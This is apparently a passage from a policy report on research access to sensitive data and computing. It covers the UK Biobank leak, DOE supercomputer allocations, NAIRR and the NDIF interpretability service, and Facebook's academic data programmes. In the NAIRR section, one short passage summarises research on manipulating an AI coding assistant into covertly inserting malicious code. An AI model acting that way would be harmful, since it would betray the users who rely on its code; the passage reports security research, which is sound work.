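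### Which safeguard failed

The two people who reportedly took the data used accounts belonging to people UK Biobank had vetted, but had never been vetted themselves. The platform already required multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the user's phone in addition to a password. But a researcher who shares a password with a colleague can share the code too. It is unclear whether the account holders willingly shared their access. Using someone else's account is harder in a supervised room, because staff can see who is at the computer.

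The setting also failed, because it blocked the original files but let altered copies through. Output checking would have helped most, because it works regardless of who is logged in or why. A file with a row for each of 500,000 people looks nothing like a table of results, so even a crude check should have stopped it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, likewise said the most important change was the end of participant-level downloads.

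Output checking would make it much harder to steal the whole dataset, but the committee was too confident in saying that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once outputs are checked. A user could still photograph the screen or hide a few records in a genuine results file. The committee itself warned that someone might prompt a model trained on the data to reproduce records. UK Biobank therefore still needs to know who is using its accounts.

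Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the leak to argue that review before access is not enough and that oversight has to continue while researchers use the data. UK Biobank formally had continuing oversight, in which each institution declared that it was following the contract and that everyone with access had registered. The committee called these declarations "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, but they came only once a year, and from the institutions being overseen. They would not reveal a shared login that the institution didn't know about or didn't want to report.

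### What contracts could do across borders

The contract gave UK Biobank clear grounds to act against the hospitals. UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya and Tongji from further access. It also banned Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union, but may reconsider those two bans when the investigation ends. It demanded that Second Xiangya delete the data it held, and has received confirmation that the data was deleted.

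But UK Biobank could not search the hospital's computers to verify the confirmation. The agreement gives it a right to audit, but auditing thousands of projects around the world is hard. An audit might find a forgotten copy on a university server, but would probably miss one on a student's own drive.

The contract was with institutions, so it gave UK Biobank little direct power over an unregistered student or a temporary employee. It did not bind Alibaba either. UK Biobank had used the company's published takedown address and hired a Chinese law firm, but it credits the rapid removal of the listings to help from the British and Chinese governments. Alibaba then began searching automatically for new listings. British investigators are considering whether someone committed an offence under the Data Protection Act. Even if they identify a suspect, they may struggle to prosecute someone who is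 in China.

In the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), an MP asked "is that it?" about the bans and wanted to know what other sanctions were available. The prospect of losing future research gives a hospital's managers a reason to supervise staff, but a ban is unlikely to worry someone who never had permission and is about to leave.

Excluding whole countries, as the US now does for its controlled genomic data, would probably have prevented these leaks. It would not have prevented the accidental leaks on GitHub or led the 700 institutions that did not respond to confirm deletion. It would also have shut out the many Chinese researchers who followed the rules, probably including the one who reported the problem.

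### The committee's recommendations

The board accepted all nine recommendations:

1. Report serious incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Prepare to email or write to every volunteer on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of data and systems.
4. Review the whole access process, including tougher sanctions.
5. Create a security team that actively looks for misuse and exposed data.
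6. Get researchers to delete downloaded data, and audit the riskiest cases.
7. Stop records of individuals from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research on re-identification with other custodians, taking new AI models into account.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

UK Biobank plans to carry out the seventh with an airlock, a holding area where software checks each file before it can leave. One contractor will build the airlock, and another will build the AI "decision engine" that classifies files by whether they contain results or people's records. Staff will review the files it can't classify.

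UK Biobank has given several dates for this system. Its public data security page lists the date as around the end of 2026. The committee's detailed schedule puts the holding area in October or November 2026 and the decision engine between April and June 2027, so the end-of-2026 date is realistic only for the holding area.

### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request, which stopped every running analysis. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say they could expect access again in early May. Researchers wrote back about thesis deadlines, conference papers and grant milestones. UK Biobank waived storage charges and the cost of interrupted computing, but it couldn't make up for the lost time. It also paused new data releases until the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

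The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, gives guidance on access to genomic data. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) notes that the guidance centres on the Five Safes. UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework, so the guidance will help only if custodians have to show how well each measure works.

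In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September and extended all projects by six months. Researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download results. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number of outputs by hand until the automated system was ready. The extension helps a permanent research group more than a doctoral student whose funding runs out in the meantime.

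UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for a project to regain access. Outside experts must vouch for the platform, the public bodies that supply health records must be satisfied, and the project and its institution must have met all their obligations. Those obligations include confirming that they have deleted data from finished projects. By withholding access, UK Biobank can therefore obtain confirmations that it had failed to get through its contracts, at least from institutions that want to come back.

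Access did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins said that an independent security firm had cleared the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report. The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a meeting on 16 December that refers to the dataset "reopening" in stages. The meeting is due to cover what researchers can take off the platform.

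## Supercomputing facilities open to outside scientists

The US Department of Energy (DOE) lets outside scientists use some of the world's fastest supercomputers, usually free of charge. DOE's main problem is scarcity, because computing time used by one team is unavailable to others. Unlike a UK Biobank user, a physicist who runs a simulation on one of these machines doesn't see anyone's private records.

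DOE calls these computers user facilities, like its X-ray sources and particle accelerators. The department pays to build and run each facility, opens it to scientists of any nationality or employer, and selects proposals on merit. Access is free for researchers who intend to publish their results, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost of its time. An engine maker could study a general problem of airflow for free and publish the findings, then pay for runs on its own unreleased design.

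The two largest machines open to outsiders in this way are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Each consists of thousands of linked computers, or nodes, and the laboratories measure use in node-hours. Frontier has more than 9,400 nodes, so an award of 1 million node-hours equals a little over four days' use of the entire machine.

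### Three ways to get time

Most outsiders get computing time through INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which awards 60% of the available time. Anyone in the world may apply. For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals and made 75 awards, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2025). Applicants requested over 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. The deadline for 2027 proposals was 15 June 2026.

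The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) serves the Department of Energy's (DOE) own priorities. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*, it favours risky projects with a high potential payoff that relate directly to DOE's mission, respond to a national emergency or bring in new kinds of user. In July 2025, the department announced awards of more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects (Department of Energy, 2025).

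*DOE Awards 1.5 billion Hours of Computing Time at Argonne* (insideHPC, 2018) put the share of supercomputer time allocated through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) at up to 20%. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 offers an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier, 16 million on Aurora and 1 million on Polaris. Frontier can supply at most about 85 million node-hours a year, so ALCC's share of Frontier is now closer to a quarter.

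ALCC applicants can request up to three years but must apply for renewal to use the second and third. The programme reassigns a percentage of unused hours to other projects on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). A census office would gain little from such a rule, because a researcher who leaves a dataset unused doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

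The directors of the two facilities distribute the remaining time, roughly a fifth, at their discretion. Researchers can ask for it at any time of year. Many use it to adapt their programs to the machine and measure how well they run, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026). Newcomers need those measurements to compete for a large award.

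### From proposal to first run

Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, won 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier for 2026 through INCITE to study how a protein on the surface of HIV moves. An INCITE application takes four months to review. A panel of international experts in the applicant's discipline judges the science, and staff at the computing facility judge whether the applicant's program is technically ready. The awards committee bases its decision on both reviews.

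The technical test matters because many good programs can't use a very large computer efficiently. Suppose that a fraction s of a program's work has to happen one step at a time, while the nodes can share the rest. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, the speedup from using N nodes instead of one is at most

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If only 0.1% of a program's work can't be split across nodes, 1,000 nodes make it about 500 times as fast and 9,000 make it about 900 times as fast. Nine times as many nodes would less than double the speed, and most of the 9,000 would be idle most of the time. The facility would do better to give the extra 8,000 nodes to other researchers, however good the science is.

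After an award, the researcher's university signs a user agreement with the laboratory's operator. The agreement covers liability, the ownership of inventions and whether the team will publish. Each team member then proves their identity and receives a way to generate one-time login codes. The laboratory also checks whether the project involves technology under export control. US law can treat showing certain technical data to a foreign colleague in Tennessee as an export to that colleague's country, which limits the promise of access for all nationalities. This might affect a project on rocket engines but would rarely affect one on a virus protein.

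Large projects also get help from staff scientists, who know the machine and can find out why a program runs slowly or fails. Without them, an excellent biologist could waste much of the awarded computing time on inefficient code. These scientists are there mainly to help the research succeed, whereas the administrator of a census laboratory spends much of the time watching for rule-breaking.

Most of this vetting therefore serves to ration time on a scarce machine. Only the identity and export checks concern whether a user might do harm, so a rejected applicant may be entirely trustworthy. Once an ordinary project begins, researchers can download their results without waiting for staff to review each file. If someone abuses an account, the laboratory can close it and keep control of the computer.

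### Protected data on the same machines

These looser arrangements don't adequately protect confidential data, such as medical records and export-controlled designs. Oak Ridge developed a security framework called CITADEL so that approved teams could analyse such data on its supercomputers. The framework keeps their logins and files separate from those of ordinary users. Researchers have used it for genetic studies in the Million Veteran Program, for which US veterans volunteered their DNA and health records.

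A project of this kind needs approval for the data as well as for the computer time. The Department of Veterans Affairs remains responsible for the veterans' records, and an excellent score from a panel of computational scientists does not entitle researchers to see them. CITADEL gives a data custodian a secure enclave on one of the world's fastest computers without the custodian having to buy its own.

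### The National AI Research Resource

Many university groups that study AI need a modest number of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, for a few months rather than several days on the Frontier supercomputer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to connect such groups with computers, data and models that other organisations provide.

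NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 partner agencies and 28 private contributors, and reports that more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students had received support. In September 2026, NSF reported a total of more than 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators. These counts are a poor measure of growth because they use different units. They also don't show how many applicants NAIRR turned away.

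The pilot has supported some work on AI security. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used its computers to develop MalInstructCoder, which tests whether an attacker can manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looks normal. They found that attackers could target the assistant itself instead of the software it writes. Researchers at Cornell University used a small starter allocation to build KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI models try to tie and untie ropes. The models did well on simple untying tasks but got worse as the knots became more complex.

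NAIRR gives researchers more computing power, but it doesn't open closed models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic contributed API access to their models, which saves researchers money but gives them only black-box access. To study a model's activations, a NAIRR team still needs a model whose weights it can obtain.

In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and awarded $35 million over five years. The centre will build a single national portal, support and train users, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent programme. It will also work with a new NSF programme of state and regional hubs.

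The award is $7 million a year and pays for organisation and services. The computing still depends on agencies, universities and companies that choose to provide it. A portal could make applying much easier, especially for a small college without specialist staff, but it can't shorten the queue if its partners supply too few GPUs.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which uses NAIRR resources, gives outsiders direct access to model internals. It hosts large models whose developers have published the weights, and runs researchers' experiments on them remotely. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, provides the machines. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to create NDIF.

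Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few university groups can run the largest ones. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers have to split it across many processors. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers to see how far this affected research. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Much better open models had appeared by then. The paper concludes that engineering work and computing costs may be part of the reason. Researchers may also choose small models because they are quicker to study, and free computing would not change that.

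Researchers write NDIF experiments with NNsight, a free software package. In an example from the same paper, the researcher gives the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The truth is the" and changes three of its activations. The experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher installs NNsight, registers for a free key and loads an outline of the model, which describes its layers but contains no weights.
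2. She writes a few lines of code that set three chosen activations in layer 16 to a value of 10. She also marks the model's output as something to save.
3. NNsight doesn't run the code yet. It converts it into an intervention graph, a list of operations and of the points where they connect to the model. Some connections copy a value out of the model's calculation, and others put a changed value back in.
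4. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
5. NDIF passes the graph to the machines that already have the model in memory. A very large model is spread over many GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights and receives the full graph.
6. The model processes the words as usual until it reaches layer 16. There the three new values replace the original ones, and the model continues from the altered activations.
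7. NDIF collects the values that the researcher marked and notifies her computer, which downloads them. The other intermediate values never leave the server.

The change makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth", which is evidence that the three activations help cause the answer. Researchers can also use NNsight to read activations, compute gradients, change weights or train a small additional model. The main restriction on a graph is that it can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't feed a value from a late layer into an earlier layer in the same run, because the late value depends on the earlier layer.

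### Sharing one model among many users

On an ordinary supercomputer, each AI team reserves its own nodes and loads its own copy of a model. NDIF keeps one copy in memory and lets many teams use it at once. The intervention graph makes this safe because an experiment adds temporary steps to the calculation without changing the model itself. Anthropic's internal system for similar experiments on its own models, Garçon, lets researchers run any code. One user's code could interfere with another's, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive.

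Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters to measure the benefit of sharing. On a reserved machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF avoided this delay because the models were already loaded, but sending the experiment over the internet added a roughly constant delay, whatever the model's size. When researchers patched activations from one run into another, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

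In a comparison with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host part of a model, NDIF performed similarly when researchers only wanted the model's ordinary output. NDIF was much faster for patching activations, because Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF changes them on the server.

Some NDIF experiments take a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, so a four-month review would make no sense for them. NDIF asks users to register, and offers its NSF-funded computers to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. INCITE is more open to foreign researchers but much more selective. Researchers anywhere can run NNsight on their own hardware.

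NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from DeepSeek's R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. It also gives a total of more than 100 universities and laboratories. The largest model it names is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Researchers can learn a great deal from that model about how large models work in general, but it may not have a safety problem that first appeared in a 2026 frontier model.

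### Why NDIF has no closed frontier model

NDIF can host a model only if it has the weights, which rules out closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation. They argue that a company could adopt the same approach while keeping its weights secret, and they encourage commercial providers to do so. Since NDIF's code is free, a company could run the service on its own computers without sending the weights to Northeastern or Illinois.

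*NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents a remote access service as a middle course between closed and open models. It argues that closed models concentrate knowledge and power in a few companies, while open models leave nobody accountable for the damage they cause. Remote access would let researchers study a model in depth without holding a copy of it. But NDIF can't yet provide that balance, because anyone who dislikes its conditions can download the same open models elsewhere.

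NDIF also has not had to protect weights from its own users. It gives them a copy of the parameters, which keeps them from damaging the original or interfering with one another's experiments, but would not keep the weights secret. A researcher who could save any value from a closed model might save parts of its weights. This would do no harm with Llama, because Meta has already published the weights. The developer of a closed model would need to restrict what researchers could save, and some of those restrictions would rule out useful experiments.

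Garçon shows that at least one closed developer has had the technical means for experiments of this kind. Opening such a system to outsiders would require more security. The developer would also have to accept that outsiders might publish unwelcome findings, a risk DOE seldom faces with the physicists who use Frontier.

### Who gets the time and who pays for it

Selecting teams for their ability to use a huge computer favours those that have already used one, because they have suitable programs, measurements to support their applications and colleagues who know what reviewers expect. Gaute Hagen's nuclear physics project received 1 million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris for 2026, according to INCITE (2026). Hagen works at Oak Ridge, which runs Frontier. Of ten other awards that the programme highlighted, three went to project leaders at other DOE laboratories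 and two to companies. These highlights are not a representative sample, but they do show that university scientists compete with DOE's own scientists.

Some concentration is deliberate, because a leadership computer exists for problems that won't fit on smaller machines. Dividing its time equally among thousands of applicants would defeat that purpose. INCITE tries to limit the advantage of established teams by committing 10% of its time to researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years. For 2027, these applicants must also never have led an INCITE project. This track produced 14 of the 75 awards for 2026. An older scientist at a small college who has never used a supercomputer doesn't qualify for it and has to rely on ALCC or a director's discretion.

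NDIF reduces this advantage more directly, because its users don't have to prove that they can run a large model. But it depends on one university team, one main grant and another institution's computers. Staff shortages like those at US statistical agencies in 2025 could also interrupt access to a computing facility, because its machines need operators. Public funding also ties facilities to government priorities, which may change under a later government. According to Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the new NAIRR centre, the centre's work is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI.

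In July 2026, Argonne asked industry for ideas about its next large AI facility, a centre with 100,000 GPUs that private investors would largely finance (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). NVIDIA is an anchor partner. Private finance could provide far more computing power than a federal budget would allow. But investors will expect a return, perhaps in machine time, and outside scientists will benefit only from the hours that the agreement with investors reserves for them.

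## Voluntary data-sharing programmes of social-media companies

Unlike the Department of Energy, a social-media company is usually the subject of the research it makes possible. Outsiders want its data to study how its product affects people and politics. Until European law began to require some access, companies could refuse. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) nevertheless ran two large programmes for academics, both of which depended on its continuing consent.

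### Two groups of academics

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had collected the data through an app and passed them to the firm, although his agreement with Facebook barred him from selling them. A few days later, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford were negotiating a way for other academics to study Facebook's effect on elections and democracy.

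*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) argues that no company would give one person both full access to its data and the freedom to publish. A consultant may see everything inside a company but usually needs its permission to publish, while an outside academic can publish freely but sees very little. The paper therefore proposes two groups with different rights. Senior academics on the commission of a new body, Social Science One, would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook and give up the right to publish what they learned there. They would choose among proposals from independent academics, who would receive data and publish without Facebook's approval.

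Eight charitable foundations with differing politics pooled the grant money, so that none of it came from Facebook. Each proposal went through peer review and a separate ethics review. If Facebook withheld something the commission needed, the commission had to say so publicly.

Facebook still had a good deal of control. It helped to appoint the two co-chairs, agreed the general topic in advance, and could stop a project that threatened users' privacy, Facebook's trade secrets or its position in a lawsuit. It also described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning that the research would be about future elections. The main dataset that followed began on 1 January 2017, so it left out the 2016 US election, which had caused much of the concern about Facebook.

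King and Persily replied that no company would share data without such rights, and that foundations also restrict the topics they fund. The comparison is weak, because a foundation is rarely the subject of the research it pays for. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the model reasonable for highly sensitive data on individuals but not necessarily for other data.

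### Twenty months of negotiation

King and Persily expected to have data ready in about two months. Social Science One announced the first grants in April 2019, nine months after inviting proposals. Each researcher and university had to sign an agreement with Facebook that contained "some stringent provisions", according to Social Science One's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*. The central dataset, on web links that people had shared, was still missing. In August BuzzFeed News reported that many teams were on hold, including one studying the 2018 Italian election, and that Facebook had withdrawn some of the data it had originally offered.

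Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, quoted the foundations' complaint that 83 scholars had only part of the data they had been led to expect, and that some could not complete their approved research. The foundations recommended winding the project down if Facebook didn't deliver the rest by 30 September. The council, which administered the grants, promised to pay them in full either way.

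In September Facebook released a smaller dataset of about 32 million links. Social Science One explained that the dataset covered only how often people had shared each link publicly, not how many people had seen it. The foundations did not renew their support, and the Hewlett Foundation said the original grant programme would end that December. Social Science One and Facebook continued without the foundations.

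The full dataset became available in February 2020. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily blame most of the delay on Facebook's "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law". Facebook sometimes argued that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even after it had removed their identities. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica.

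Facebook had reason to be careful, since an academic's breach of contract had led to a fine. *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* (Nayak, 2020) reports that the company committed more than $11 million and 20 full-time staff to the project. But regulators could punish Facebook for sharing too much, while sharing too little brought only some bad publicity. A company in that position will tend to delay even if it has nothing to hide. King and Persily asked regulators to protect companies that share data responsibly, and even to make sharing compulsory.

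The new release covered 38 million links. It gave the number of people who had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to each link, broken down by country, month, age group and gender, and in the US also by political leaning. Researchers analysed the data on a platform that Facebook controlled. Nayak says Facebook reviewed papers only to check that they did not reveal confidential or personal information.

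### How noise limits the estimates

Facebook first planned to rely on k-anonymity, which requires each combination of characteristics in a dataset to match at least k people. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project switched to differential privacy because privacy experts objected that k-anonymity gave no substantive guarantee. Facebook had retained four of the paper's five authors as advisers, but their terms gave them control of the text.

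The guarantee in this dataset protects single actions, such as one person's "like" of one link, but does not fully protect everything a person did on Facebook. Facebook chose the amount of noise so that 99% of users would get nearly full protection, which leaves the most active 1% with less. Kifer and colleagues call this a "principled compromise" and say that a company using it should keep working towards protecting all of a user's activity.

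Facebook added a random number, centred on zero, to each count. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) gives the standard deviation of the noise as 2,228 for views, 22 for likes and 10 for each emoji reaction. Suppose that 1,000 German women aged 25 to 34 saw a link in March 2018. The published figure would have a 95% chance of being within about 4,400 (1.96 × 2,228) of the true count, and about a one in three chance of being negative.

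Adding rows together reduces the relative error, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. For n rows of 1,000 real views each, the real total is 1,000n, but the standard deviation of its noise is 2,228√n.

| Rows added | Real views | Range of the published total in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | −3,400 to 5,400 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 56,000 to 144,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 9.6 million to 10.4 million |

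Researchers can therefore get good estimates when they compare all the news sites in a country, but often not when they follow a single false story. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* explains that the table has a row for every combination of three gender categories, seven age groups and 31 months, even for months when nobody saw the link. Adding up these 651 rows to find a link's total views in one country gives noise with a standard deviation of about 57,000, so a story that 20,000 people saw would look much like one that nobody saw.

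Meta advises researchers to use only the period just after a link first appears, when it gets most of its views. Two months of data have 42 rows, which reduces the standard deviation of the error in the total to about 14,400, still large compared with 20,000 views. Changing negative counts to zero doesn't help, because it removes some of the downward errors and keeps all the upward ones.

Noise also distorts relationships. Suppose a researcher uses views to predict how often people share a link. If V is the variance of the real view counts and σ² the variance of the noise added to them, a simple regression gives on average

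estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + σ²).

When the real counts vary as much as the noise, the relationship looks half as strong as it is. Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that in more complicated analyses the noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. Their correction removes these biases but leaves larger margins of error. It works because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added.

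### Links with fewer than 100 shares

Facebook also left out any link that fewer than about 100 people had shared publicly, to avoid exposing private material such as a family's photo album. This omission got less attention than the noise but may have misled researchers more. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with records from a representative panel of US desktop users, sorting the sites those users reached from Facebook into fake news, other news and everything else.

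In December 2018, fake news accounted for 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset but only 2.5% in the panel. When the team looked up the panel's links in Facebook's dataset, they found 84% of the fake-news links, 50% of the other news links and 23% of the rest. Fake news passes the cut-off more often because people tend to share it publicly, whereas someone who clicks on an advertisement for shoes rarely shares it.

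Evans and King's correction for noise can't restore the missing links. Allen and colleagues suggested relying on differential privacy alone, or publishing only the website's name for rarely shared links. Facebook may have had legal reasons to omit these links as well as add noise. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Meta staff and university researchers on similar data releases, notes that some privacy laws could be read as banning statistics about very few people, however much noise a company adds.

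### The missing half of US users

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed content in the US. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian social-media researcher, noticed that the report's figures did not match the data Facebook had given to academics. Facebook then admitted that the academic dataset included only about half of its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that these were the people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reported that Facebook apologized by email and on a conference call with 47 people.

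The error did more harm to studies of what people saw than to studies of what they shared. Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021) recalculated their results in *Cracking Open the News Feed* and found that the faulty data had contained 77.3% of all shares but only 59.1% of views. The missing users mostly read without sharing.

Allen and colleagues report in their 2022 addendum to the research note that the corrected dataset put fake news at 7% of clicks, down from 10%. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse, which counts against any suspicion that the company omitted the missing users on purpose. The corrected figure was still almost three times the panel's 2.5%, because the 100-share cut-off remained.

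King and Persily had intended the commission to vouch for the data, but it missed the mistake. An outsider found it only because he could compare the dataset with other figures Facebook had published. An academic with only the prepared dataset had little chance of noticing that data for half the country was missing.

Despite these problems, the dataset allowed outsiders to do some research they couldn't otherwise have done. For example, *Cracking Open the EU Newsfeed* (2023) used it to compare how widely people viewed and shared reliable and unreliable news in the US, France, Germany and Italy.

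### The 2020 US election study

A dataset of past counts can show what people saw, but to learn whether it changed them, researchers need to alter some people's feeds and compare those people with everyone else. Only the company can run such an experiment. In August 2020 Facebook announced a study of this kind. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics, who worked with Facebook's own researchers.

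Facebook's staff handled the raw data on individuals, and the company paid for recruitment, participants and data collection. The academics took no money from Facebook and covered their own costs through universities and foundations. They registered their analysis plans in advance, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Facebook could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

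The first results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In three experiments, the team changed the feeds of randomly chosen, consenting users for three months around the election and surveyed them about their views.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what users saw | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Facebook's ranking | More political content and more from untrustworthy sources | Less time on Facebook; no detectable change in polarisation |
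| No reshared posts | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Less knowledge of the news; no detectable change in polarisation |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | More varied sources and less uncivil language | No detectable change in political attitudes |

A fourth paper mapped the political news that 208 million US users could see. It found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different news, and that most stories that fact-checkers had rated false had a mainly conservative audience.

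The experiments are good evidence that these changes, made for three months during a heated campaign, had little effect on political attitudes. They can't show the effects of using Facebook for years, or of changing everyone's feed at once, which would lead politicians and publishers to adjust what they post.

Facebook and the academics had also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the collaboration. In an article published in *Science* alongside the results, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics could decide what to write, but they depended on Facebook's staff to tell them what data existed and how its systems worked, so they couldn't ask for data they didn't know about.

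A 2024 dispute illustrated his point. Around the 2020 election, Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures to limit the spread of false claims about voting fraud. In a letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues argued that these measures had changed the ranked feed during the experiment. The users who kept that feed served as the comparison group, so the ranking algorithm looked better at limiting misinformation than it would have in normal times. Readers could wrongly conclude that the usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

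Meta replied that it had not hidden the emergency measures, which it had announced in 2020. That is a fair response to any charge of concealment, but it doesn't resolve the scientific problem. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feed as it was during those months. The results don't show how the experiment would have turned out with the ordinary feed, and only Meta could repeat it to find out.

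Partnerships between platforms and universities have also been open only to a select few researchers, mostly from the US, according to *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025). A political scientist in Kenya or Brazil had no comparable way to test Facebook's effect on an election there.

### The end of free access to Twitter and CrowdTangle

Many researchers studied public posts through an API, which required no partnership. In 2021 Twitter opened a free academic track that let approved researchers collect 10 million posts a month. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced the end of free access. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) puts the new prices at $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for a million. At the higher tier's rate, the old academic allowance would cost $50,000 a month.

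The change shut down studies and tools, including Botometer, which estimated whether an account was automated. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access, surveyed 167 researchers, who listed 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, according to Reuters. People who had lost access were probably more likely to answer, so these figures don't show what share of all Twitter research was affected. They also leave out studies that researchers never started because of the price.

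Musk said that scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing the free service. That might justify closing anonymous free accounts, but Twitter had already checked the identity and purpose of researchers on the academic track. In January 2024 the company, by then called X, announced a new research service, but Burnat and Davidson had found no details or launch date by the end of that year.

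CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool, showed how many people had shared, liked or commented on public posts. Journalists and academics used it to follow what was spreading in real time. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms and that its newer product, the Meta Content Library, offered more. The criticism had some merit, because CrowdTangle counted reactions to a post but not the number of people who had seen it.

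Researchers also lost a way to check Meta's other data. Allen and colleagues had used CrowdTangle's share counts to confirm that the web-links dataset overrepresented fake news because of its 100-share cut-off, not because of a difference between desktop and mobile users.

Burnat and Davidson argue that privacy can't be the main reason for such closures, because the companies give commercial partners more data than they give academics. Reddit, for instance, began charging for large-scale use of its API in 2023 but supplies data to OpenAI under a commercial agreement. Scott and Seiling add that posts by real people have become valuable for training AI models, which gives platforms a reason to charge for them or keep them from competitors.

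Burnat and Davidson also try to show a pattern over time by pairing each restriction with a new use of AI on the same platform. For example, they pair the end of Twitter's free access with the release of its chatbot Grok in November 2023, about nine months after Twitter announced the restriction. This argument is less convincing because large platforms introduce AI features so often that almost any restriction will fall near one.

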